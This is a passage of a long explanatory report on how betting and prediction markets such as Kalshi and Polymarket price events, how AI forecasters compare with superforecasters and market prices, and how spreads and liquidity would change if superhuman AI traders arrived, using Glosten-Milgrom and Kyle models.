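# How betting and prediction markets would respond to superhuman AI traders

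## How betting prices are made and who profits from them

A betting market lets people stake money on an uncertain event, such as an election, a football match or the next inflation figure, and the odds or prices at which they bet can serve as a forecast. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40 percent chance, as Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains. Monthly trading on the two platforms rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew, which counts each contract at its $1 face value. Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (2026).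 Nearly half of that was parlays, which are bets that pay only if several events all happen.

People usually trust a betting price because anyone who knows better can make money by correcting it. If a contract costs 40 cents and a well-informed trader puts the chance at 60 percent, she buys, which pushes the price up. The same reasoning applies if the trader is a machine, which raises the question of what happens to the price when the best-informed traders are machines that beat everyone else.

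An AI trader is a software agent, usually built on a large language model, that forms its own probability estimates and places its own bets. It is superhuman if, on the questions being traded, it makes money against every human trader after costs. AI traders already have access to these markets. In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its customers could use AI agents to trade event contracts through a partnership with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Hedge funds are also testing models on Kalshi (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*), although an economist cited in that article thinks parlays account for most of the increase in institutional trading.

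### From odds to probabilities

Many bookmakers and exchanges quote decimal odds, which give the total amount a winning bet returns for each unit staked. Dividing 1 by the odds gives the probability at which the bet would break even. Whelan (2025), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, uses odds from the betting exchange Betfair on a Germany–Italy soccer match in March 2025 as an example.

| Outcome | Decimal odds | 1 ÷ odds | Rescaled to 100% |
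|---|---|---|---|
| Germany win | 1.93 | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| Draw | 3.9 | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| Italy win | 4.3 | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Total | | 100.7% | 100% |

Real probabilities add up to 100 percent, so the extra 0.7 points are a cost of betting. At a bookmaker, the excess is the firm's margin. On Betfair, it goes to the customers who posted the odds, and Betfair charges a separate commission, typically 2 percent of winnings. After that commission, the German odds of 1.93 are worth 1 + (0.93 × 0.98), or 1.91. Adjusting all three outcomes this way raises the total to about 102 percent.

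Ordinary bookmakers take a larger margin on longshots, whereas the rescaling in the last column assumes an even margin on every outcome. Their rescaled odds therefore still overstate the chances of longshots. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2026) explains the uneven margin with an example in which Manchester City has an 80 percent chance of beating Burnley. A bettor who puts City's chance at 90 percent will accept odds of 1.11, a ninth below the break-even odds of 1.25. A bettor who puts Burnley's chance at 30 percent, when it is really 20, will accept 3.33, a third below the break-even odds of 5. Whelan and Hegarty found this pattern in the loss rates for 150,000 ordinary soccer bets, but not in Asian handicap betting on the same games, a competitive market whose customers are highly sensitive to price.

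### Four ways to make a price

A bookmaker, or sportsbook, is a firm that sets odds and takes the other side of every bet. Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, found that bookmakers took large positions on games and profited because they predicted the results better than their customers did. This contradicts one common account, in which they shift the odds until the stakes on each side balance. In *How Do Markets Function?* (2003), he had reported little evidence that any bettors could systematically beat the bookmaker, at least in American football. A superhuman trader would predict results better than the bookmaker, removing the advantage that these profits depend on.

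Bookmakers already distinguish between sharps and recreational bettors. A sharp on average gets better odds than the market's final odds, for example by regularly getting 2.2 on teams that end up at 2.0. Recreational bettors bet for enjoyment or loyalty and lose money on average; economists call them noise traders. Ed Salmons, vice president of risk management at SuperBook USA, told NASCAR that about 90 percent of the money on driver-against-driver matchups came from sharps and other professionals, and that the firm tried roughly to break even on those bets. It made its money on bets such as the race winner, where the public placed about 80 percent of the stakes. A bookmaker may also protect itself by refusing bets or reducing their size. Whelan notes that retail bookmakers tend to set personal stake limits based on a customer's betting history.

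On an exchange, customers trade with one another through a list of standing offers, and the operator earns fees. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes such a list on Kalshi on May 7, 2025, six days before the release of the April inflation figure. A customer could buy Yes on "above 0.3 percent" for 32 cents, or No for 72 cents. No cost 72 cents because another customer had offered 28 cents for Yes. The spread is the 4-cent gap between the 32 cents it took to buy Yes and the 28 cents one could sell it for. The midpoint, 30 cents, is the natural reading of the market's forecast, though Kalshi displayed the last traded price, which was 28 cents. Kalshi charged whoever accepted an offer at 32 cents a fee of about 1.5 cents a contract, whichever side won.

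When a sharp wins on an exchange, the loser is the customer on the other side of the trade. Often that is a market maker, a trader or algorithm that continually offers to both buy and sell, hoping to earn the spread. Its constant problem is adverse selection, the loss from trading with people who know more than it does. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a Kalshi market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity brothers bought No, and the price of Yes fell from roughly 70 cents to 30. Bezos did not attend. A market maker who took the Yes side at 70 cents against one of those students, and held it, lost all 70 cents, and a spread of a few cents covers very little of that loss.

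In a racing pool, nobody knows the final odds until betting closes. The operator pools all the stakes, takes a cut and divides the rest among the winners. At Keeneland, a racetrack in Kentucky, the cut on win bets is 16 percent, and computer-assisted teams supply 23 percent of all the money staked, according to Keeneland's *Our Commitment to the Wagering Experience*. Suppose a win pool there holds $100,000, of which $20,000 is on one horse. That horse would pay $84,000 ÷ $20,000, or $4.20 for each dollar staked. If a computer team then bets $5,000 on it in the last seconds, the payout drops to $88,200 ÷ $25,000, or about $3.53. If the horse wins, the team makes a profit of $12,640, all of which comes out of the payouts of others who backed the horse. The track's cut grows by $800. A consultants' report for the National Thoroughbred Racing Association concluded that such late computer betting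 had in effect raised the cut for all other players (Hegarty, 2004, *Computer bets hurt players*).

An automatic formula can take the other side of every bet. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out the standard one, the LMSR. It always quotes a price, so a single trader can bet without finding a partner, and it moves the price after every trade. A sponsor covers the traders' net gains, and the most it can lose is known in advance. For any given outcome, the sponsor's loss depends only on the starting and final prices, not on how many people traded. A sharp who wins is paid by the sponsor, who gets a better forecast in return.

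### Where the sharps' profits come from

Without a sponsor, a sharp's winnings have to come from other people in the market, mostly recreational bettors, either directly or through a middleman. Bartlett and O'Hara traced this on Kalshi using 41.6 million trades. In markets about a single company or person, where inside knowledge is most likely, market makers and others with standing offers won on 63.4 percent of contracts. They earned 16.34 cents when they won and lost 23.13 cents when they lost, for a profit of about 1.9 cents per contract. In markets on broad matters such as inflation or stock indexes, they made only 0.8 cents. They made more in the single-company and single-person markets because the customers accepting their offers there also overpaid most for Yes, and those customers' losses covered the insiders' gains.

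Profits and influence over prices are concentrated in a small group of traders. Gomez-Cram studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts between 2023 and 2025 in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* and found that about 3 percent earned persistent profits and were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the truth. The majority supplied most of the trading volume, and their losses paid the 3 percent. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) has similar evidence from Kalshi's 2024 election markets. Casual traders from Republican and Democratic neighborhoods differed by about seven percentage points in the direction of their trades, but the gap was zero among people with more than 100 trades.

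These findings weaken the idea that prices come from the wisdom of a crowd. A small, well-informed minority already sets the price, so it would be less strange if AI traders joined or displaced it. But this arrangement depends on a majority who keep betting even though they lose. They may do so, since *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing* (Gouker and Ramsey, 2026) argues from the history of online betting that most customers care little about getting the best odds. If AI traders win so much that recreational bettors leave anyway, or market makers withdraw their offers, better-informed traders will have nobody to bet against and no reason to move the price.

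### What a reader may want from a price

The first thing most readers ask of a price is accuracy, and the commonest measure of it is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. For a price of 70 cents:

Event happens: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09  
Event does not happen: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

A lower score is better. If events priced at 70 cents happen 70 percent of the time, the average score is (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50 percent to everything. Scores are comparable only on the same or similar questions, because any forecaster will score better on a list of near-certainties.

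By this sort of standard, prediction markets do fairly well. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives* found Kalshi's prices more accurate than every poll-based forecaster on the 2024 national race. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were broadly accurate and became more so toward closing, but that low-priced contracts were markedly overpriced. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money. At that rate, leaving fees aside, an event priced at 5 cents happens about 2 percent of the time. Asterisk (2026) examined several thousand potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that higher volume went with greater accuracy only in markets lasting 90 days or longer, about a quarter of the sample.

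An accurate price may still be of no use to someone who already has the same information. A price is informative to the extent that it reduces a reader's uncertainty about the outcome beyond what the reader could learn elsewhere. Interest-rate contracts make up 85 percent of the volume in the markets that Asterisk classes as helping people interpret news, but readers can already get interest-rate forecasts from futures prices and professional economists. Contracts on company earnings seem more informative. Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues found that the prices of these contracts were more accurate than analysts' forecasts and helped explain how share prices moved when earnings were announced, beyond what the analysts' forecasts could explain.

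*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) makes a related distinction between prices that forecast well and prices that reveal what a decision maker needs to know. It describes a model in which speculators never investigate a possible investment, so the firm's managers never make it, and the share price correctly reflects that it won't be made. The forecast is perfect, but the managers learn nothing about whether the investment would have been a good one. AI traders could produce a simpler version of this problem. If they all run on a model that the reader can also consult, the price may be an excellent forecast yet give the reader no information beyond what they could get by asking the model directly.

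Some readers also need a price that resists interested parties, meaning people who gain from a misleading price or can influence the event itself. Kalshi has sanctioned a political candidate who bet on his own race. *Prediction Laundering* (2026) argues that on Polymarket a few traders with a lot of capital can dominate a price that the public takes for a collective opinion. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) summarizes the standard reply, which is that a manipulator who pushes a price away from the truth offers easy profits to informed traders, who push it back, sometimes further than they otherwise would have. This reply holds only where informed traders are present and willing to trade. Making a price more resistant can also make it less accurate. For example, a rule that kept out the students who traded on the Bezos family's plans would have made the price worse, because their trades improved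 it.

People have long hoped to gather information this way. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people, and in 2000 Robin Hanson, the inventor of the LMSR, proposed futarchy, a system of government that would use markets to judge whether policies work. Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars said in 2007 that prediction markets could substantially improve public and private decisions. Some people now want to use them to oversee AI systems, reasoning that a market pays whoever spots a fault, including one the overseer would have missed. These uses all assume that those with knowledge have a reason to trade and that everyone else can rely on the resulting price. Anyone who runs such a market, or has to judge its price, needs to find out who the sharpest traders are and predict how everyone else will react to them. The next steps are to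 set rules on limits, fees and subsidies, test for manipulation and for errors the AI traders share, and decide what the price may be used for.

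## Finding out whether AI agents are the sharpest traders in a market

A search for the sharpest traders can start with the most profitable accounts, but profit does not show how a trader made the money. An AI trader can win because its probability estimates are better than the market's, because it reacts to news faster, or because it checks hundreds of small markets that most people ignore. These advantages affect prices differently. Better estimates make prices more informative, while faster reactions mostly move prices sooner to where they were already heading. Diligence improves prices in neglected markets but does little for a presidential election market that thousands of people already watch.

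### Telling estimates, speed and diligence apart

To test an agent's estimates, record its probability and the market price at the same moment on many questions, then compare their Brier scores. The agent should commit to a number before it sees the price, since otherwise it can score well by copying. Even a valuable advantage looks small on this measure. If a contract costs 50 cents and the true chance is 56 percent, the price's expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by only (0.56 − 0.50)², or 0.0036. The same gap is worth money, though. Suppose the spread is 4 cents, so that a buyer pays 52, and Kalshi charges a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price), the formula used by Arora and Malpani (2026) in *PredictionMarketBench*. The expected profit per contract is then:

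56 − 52 − 1.75 = 2.25 cents

A profit of this size is hard to distinguish from luck, because each contract pays either a dollar or nothing. A trader needs about 2,000 contracts on unrelated events before the average profit is two standard errors above zero. Someone who trades ten markets a week would need nearly four years to show she was better than the market, while an agent that trades 300 a week would need about seven weeks. Bookmakers get a quicker indication from closing line value, which is how much better a bettor's odds were than the final odds.

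The effect of speed is easier to check, by replaying the agent's trades at the prices available a minute, an hour and a day later. If most of the profit disappears after a minute, the agent was taking offers that others had not yet updated, which traders call latency arbitrage. If the profit remains after a day's delay, little of it came from speed.

To test whether an agent profits from diligence, researchers can have it and some skilled people forecast every market on the same list. If the agent beats them when it can choose its own markets but only matches them on the shared list, its profits come from covering more markets. In that case, its account should also show modest profits in a very large number of markets.

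Some profitable strategies involve no opinion about the event. Arora and Malpani replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026 with three automated traders. An agent built on a small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, lost 2.77 percent, and a program that traded at random lost 0.13 percent. A simple rule made 1.67 percent by buying when a price was unusually far below its recent average and selling when it was unusually far above. Four events are too few to rank the strategies, and nearly all of the rule's profit came from one volatile Bitcoin market. But the rule used no information about Bitcoin, the weather or football beyond the price, so an operator would have been wrong to attribute its profit to forecasting skill.

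### AI forecasts against the best human forecasters

The most direct evidence on how well AI systems estimate probabilities comes from forecasting competitions, where speed matters little and everyone answers similar questions. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The difference between Cassi and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, far too high to tell them apart.

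Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, where looking up past frequencies helps a lot. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on those questions by May. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on these questions too.

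Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the superforecasters in the comparison had made their predictions only once, in July 2024. The institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with systems answering different questions in 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although teams consistently do better than individuals. Both points are fair, and the institute had acknowledged that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

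FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids the problem by recruiting professional forecasters for each season. The rules favor the humans. In the spring 2026 tournament, which Wilson (2026) describes in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, ten professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. Bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts on the questions both had answered.

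| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the professionals gave that outcome 60 percent, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it about 49 percent, and −0.26 means they gave it 59.8 percent. The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much in most seasons. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also ranked everyone individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all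 274 scored −12.08.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, are similar but noisier. In spring 2026, the best bot, entered by the startup Preseen, finished third, behind two humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten positions. Preseen's spring entry had dropped to about 40th. The Cup also rewards answering more questions. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, but most of the entrants it beat had answered few questions. Among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd.

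Diligence also improves the estimates. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, recounts that its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He says a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Models that do no research forecast much worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the wording of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions resolved on or after June 30, 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, even though three of them had training data that ran past that date. Answering every question with the overall frequency of Yes would have scored 0.216.

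### AI forecasts against the market price

To make money in a market, a trader has to see where the price is wrong. Matching the best human forecasters is not enough, because the price already reflects what many good forecasters think. ForecastBench has data on this because its market questions include the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, which entrants may use.

AI models forecast much better when they can see the market price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which always answering 50 percent earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Its operators ran their own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that these models scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. A forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and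 Cassi 76.6, so most of a high score can come from the market. Good Judgment points to an earlier model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. A high correlation doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree. But an agent that does copy the price has no reason to trade, however good its score.

Dominus therefore compared each entrant with the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions. Of the 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the lucky results expected from 527 tests.

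The underlying scores use the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the comparison as being with the price the entrants saw. The due-date price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, so a few of the 442 may have done no worse than if they had copied the older one. The newer price is still the right comparison for a would-be trader, who can no longer buy at the older one.

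Two entrants came close. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the market's, and the median superforecaster's was 0.017 lower. Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the numbers, so they can arguably be tested on their own, and in those tests both beat the market (p = 0.004 and 0.017). But the size of Cassi's lead is a reason for caution. By the arithmetic in the 56 percent example, it implies that prices were typically at least 15 percentage points away from the best available estimate, which is hard to believe of a busy market. Some of the lead may be luck, and some may come from inaccurate prices, since Polymarket is the only one of the four platforms supplying the questions where people trade for real money.

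The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on a busy market, interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system did only as well as the market on decisions since November 2024, and in its reasoning for one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90. One meeting is little evidence of who forecasts better, but the AI's reliance on market prices suggests that it would have found few reasons to bet against them.

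### What AI traders have earned

The most striking trading result comes from the founder of Preseen, who told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten). Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, because a series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying a stake 57,000 times, and Kalshi's fees lower that chance further.

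When asked, the founder said he could not do it again. The same multiple would have turned $2 million into more than $100 billion, which is most of the total that Kalshi's customers traded in the third quarter of 2026. He explained that there is only so much easy money on Kalshi, that his AI had already taken it, and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. Alexander's explanation is that a skilled person may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out a probability, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. Preseen's uneven record in the Metaculus Cup also suggests that its estimates are about as good as those of top humans, and that much of the money came from diligence.

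Agents with less preparation have mostly lost money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, could search the web and take notes, and decided whether to trade. All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. Models did much better when their first predictions were more accurate, but the amount of research they did made no difference.

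The same models lost only 1.1 percent on average on Polymarket, where they began trading in February. They could search the whole exchange, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 recurring series of markets. This fits the idea that much of an agent's advantage lies in finding neglected markets, though the Polymarket run was also half as long. The results also suffered because the agents accepted standing offers instead of posting their own, and Zhang and colleagues valued each position at its immediate sale price, so every purchase began with a loss equal to the spread. These were ordinary models with a few basic tools, and newer ones have since replaced them. Their losses show that a strong general model was not automatically a profitable trader in early 2026, but are weak evidence about a specialized system at the end of the year.

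Larger groups of agents have traded cryptocurrencies. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents, all running the same Qwen model, that traded their users' money for 21 days, and a later group that traded mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and the later one lost money. The users had set up their own agents, often with their own written strategies, so these results may be closer than Preseen's to what ordinary users can expect.

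### How much of the trading is automated

A market operator would also like to know how many of its traders are machines. A widely repeated estimate of the automated share is 30 percent, but it comes from vendors' blogs and no scholarly count supports it. Researchers can usually see an account's trades but not who or what placed them.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Kalshi's 2024 election markets. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79 percent of the volume and had the highest returns of any group. The data cover 33 days, so these accounts averaged more than 150 trades a day, which suggests they used software, though it need not have been AI. Among accounts with over 100 trades, four-fifths of the volume came from traders who held positions on both sides of a contract, as conventional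 market-making programs do.

Polymarket is just as concentrated. In *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), the top 1 percent of addresses that posted offers supplied 84.1 percent of the volume traded against such offers. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers 3.1 million wallets, the accounts from which people trade on Polymarket, and finds that the top 1 percent account for 79.2 percent of the money. Only three of the 100 wallets that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events. One would expect a diligent agent to trade in a huge number of events, but the wallets that do so are mostly not the ones trading the largest sums. This agrees with the Preseen founder's account of a strategy that can use only a limited amount of money.

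A list of the most profitable wallets does not show which traders are skilled. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) examined 15,412 Polymarket wallets in the top 1 percent by past profit and warned against treating their activity as proof of skill, because the ranking selects winners after the fact. With millions of wallets, some will have won by chance. An operator can avoid this selection problem by choosing the top accounts on one set of markets and measuring their profits on a later set, much as Metaculus picks its bot team on separate questions.

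Brokers are making it easier to automate trades, but this does not necessarily add AI traders to a market. Customers of the investing app Public describe a strategy to an AI agent in ordinary language. As Grigera Naón explains, the agent turns the strategy into fixed rules, the customer approves them, and the agent cannot trade outside them. A customer might have it buy a contract whenever the odds of a rate cut fall below some level. The agent monitors the market day and night and reacts quickly, but it trades on its owner's opinion. If products like this spread, automated orders on an exchange could rise sharply with no improvement in the estimates behind them.

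### How much better forecasts could get

So far, AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near term, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They think that chance limits how well anyone can forecast these events, and that trained people are already near the limit.

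Alexander contrasts this prediction with the trend in AI scores. On Metaculus's scale, professional forecasters scored about 36 in July 2026, and he estimated that the best specialized AI systems scored about 31 and that AI was improving by 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would catch up with the professionals around the end of 2026 and be well ahead a year later. FutureEval's results are consistent with both views for now. The bots' deficit against the professionals shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, but the latest improvement, from −1.25 to −0.26, could easily be due to chance. If the bots beat the professionals by a clear margin for several seasons, that would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

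Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting accuracy has a ceiling, citing a 2010 study he coauthored. It found that prediction markets were only 3 percent more accurate than simple statistical models on sports and 6 percent more accurate on film revenues, which suggests that most of the remaining variation was unpredictable. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches unpredictable. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50 percent. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans.

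Alexander estimated how far the best possible AI could outperform very good human forecasters by extrapolating from earlier advances, including the growing lead of chess programs over human champions. He imagined a market that such forecasters had priced at 50 percent and asked what probability the AI would give, on average, to events that went on to happen. His answers ranged from 54 to 62 percent.

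An improvement of four points would be worth a great deal to a trader. Suppose an AI puts half of these events at 64 percent and half at 36, and they happen at exactly those rates. Of the events that happen, 64 percent are ones it had put at 64 and the rest are ones it had put at 36, so its average forecast for them is (0.64 × 64) + (0.36 × 36), or about 54 percent. But on every contract it can buy something worth 64 cents for about 50, for a profit of roughly 10 cents after the spread and fee used earlier. Even Alexander's lowest estimate would therefore let an AI comfortably beat every human in such a market. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI traders could still take most of the profits through speed and diligence, which don't require judging an election better than a trained person.

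## Predicting how spreads, prices and other traders react

When AI traders start taking most of the profits in a market, market makers change their quotes, rival developers enter, and recreational bettors may give up. In the early 1980s, economists worked out much of what to expect, using models in which an "insider" trades against people who know less. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985), Glosten and Milgrom allow their insiders to be people who are merely "particularly skillful in processing public information", which is a fair description of a good AI trader.

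### How the spread depends on who is trading

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, customers arrive one at a time to trade with a market maker that can't tell who is informed. The market maker has no running costs, and competition pushes its expected profit on every trade to zero. In a simple example, a $1 contract pays out if an event with a 50 percent chance happens. A share *a* of the customers know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random.

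If the event is going to happen, all the informed customers buy, along with half of the others. If it isn't, the only buyers are random ones:

Chance of a purchase if the event will happen: a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2  
Chance of a purchase if it won't: (1 − a)/2

These add up to 1, and the two outcomes were equally likely to begin with, so by Bayes' rule a purchase raises the probability of the event to (1 + a)/2. The market maker breaks even by charging that price. By the same reasoning, it will pay a seller (1 − a)/2.

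Spread: (1 + a)/2 − (1 − a)/2 = a

If 5 percent of customers know the outcome, the quotes are 52.5 and 47.5 cents. Out of 500 purchases at 52.5 cents, an average of 25 come from informed customers, who gain 47.5 cents each, and 475 come from random bettors, who lose an average of 2.5 cents each. The informed customers' total gain and the random bettors' total loss are both about $11.88. If half the customers know the outcome, the quotes are 75 and 25 cents.

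An AI trader, though, usually has only a better estimate of the outcome, not certainty. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which the spread is the informed share of customers multiplied by the difference between the two values that an informed customer may know the contract to have. The AI in the earlier example estimates 64 or 36 percent on events priced at 50, so the difference is 28 cents. If half of the customers are such AI traders, the spread is 14 cents, instead of the 50 cents it would be if they knew the outcome. If 5 percent are, it is 1.4 cents.

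The spread also keeps out informed traders whose edge doesn't cover it, a point that *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) traces to Copeland and Galai. If a contract can be bought at 57 cents and sold at 43, an AI that puts the chance at 55 percent doesn't trade, and the price never reflects its information.

These quotes apply only to the first trade. The market maker learns something from every trade, and learns faster when more of its customers are informed. Suppose the event is going to happen. By Glosten and Milgrom's method, the market maker needs an average of 600 trades to become 95 percent sure of this if 5 percent of customers know it, but only 6 if half do. The spread shrinks toward zero as the market maker becomes surer.

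News about an election keeps arriving, so informed traders keep gaining new advantages. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022) models this case with an asset whose value changes continually. When the number of informed traders rises, the spread widens at first and then returns to its old level, but the price becomes permanently closer to the true value. Each trade is more likely to come from an informed trader, but the market maker's price is usually less wrong when it does, and in the long run these two effects on the spread cancel out.

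In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) found something similar in a simulation where market makers learned what to quote by trial and error. Informed orders hurt market makers most when few traders were informed. As the informed share grew, market makers' profits tended to rise because prices followed the true value more closely. An operator who sees spreads widen just after AI traders arrive should therefore not assume the damage is permanent. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) already applies this theory to prediction markets, using a Glosten–Milgrom term to forecast hourly price movements on Kalshi.

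### How a market can close

The market maker needs a wider spread if recreational bettors can refuse a bad price. In an example adapted from Glosten and Milgrom, recreational bettors' valuations of a $1 contract are spread evenly between zero and $1. When the market maker asks 75 cents, only the quarter who value the contract above that price will buy. That leaves fewer people to cover its losses to informed customers, so it has to widen the spread further, which drives away more recreational bettors. If a is the informed share of customers, the break-even spread rises from a to a/(1 − a).

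| Share of customers who know the outcome | Spread if others trade at any price | Spread if others can refuse | Recreational bettors who still trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 cents | 5.3 cents | 95% |
| 25% | 25 cents | 33.3 cents | 67% |
| 40% | 40 cents | 66.7 cents | 33% |
| 50% | 50 cents | No trade | None |

At 50 percent, the market closes. Glosten and Milgrom point out that it will then tend to stay closed, because without trades the insiders' information stays hidden and the market maker faces as much risk as before. The market can reopen only if the insiders leave or their information becomes public in some other way. Glosten and Milgrom note that everyone could be better off if the market maker accepted losses on some trades and made them up on others, but in their model competition forces it to break even on each trade.

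An AI with estimates of 64 and 36 does less harm. With the same recreational bettors, and AI traders as half of the customers, the spread is about 15 cents and 85 percent of the recreational bettors still trade. But it is implausible that some of those bettors would pay nearly a dollar for a contract worth 50 cents. If their valuations are instead distributed evenly between 40 and 60 cents, and AI traders make up 23 percent of customers, the spread is about 12 cents and two-fifths of the recreational bettors still trade. At 24 percent, the market maker can't break even with any pair of quotes.

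The operator of such a market would get little warning. The calculation also suggests that a superhuman trader's effect depends heavily on how much people will pay for the enjoyment of betting. A football market where fans don't care about the odds could survive far more AI traders than a market on next month's inflation figure.

### What competition does to prices and profits

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, each customer trades a single contract. An AI trader also has to decide how much to buy, knowing that a large order will move the price against it. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models that decision. One insider knows the asset's value, and noise traders submit random orders. Market makers see only the combined total and set the price at their best estimate of the value given that total. The insider can profit because the noise traders' orders hide its own.

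Suppose the price is 50 cents, the AI's estimate is 64 cents, and each 1,000 contracts it buys raise the price by a cent. Buying 14,000 contracts would raise the price it pays to 64 cents, leaving no expected profit. The most profitable order is half that size, 7,000 contracts at 57 cents each, for an expected profit of $490. Half is the best size for any estimate, so on average the price moves only halfway to the AI's estimate, and half of the original variance remains. Laboratory markets with human traders have done slightly worse. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 664 such markets, in which prices captured almost all public information but less than half of the private information.

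Rivals with the same information leave less of it out of the price. If an AI holds back to keep the price low, the others buy the contracts it left. With N identical traders, the price moves N/(N + 1) of the way to their estimate, and the formulas in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* (Dridi and Germain, 2000) give the results:

Variance left = original variance ÷ (N + 1)  
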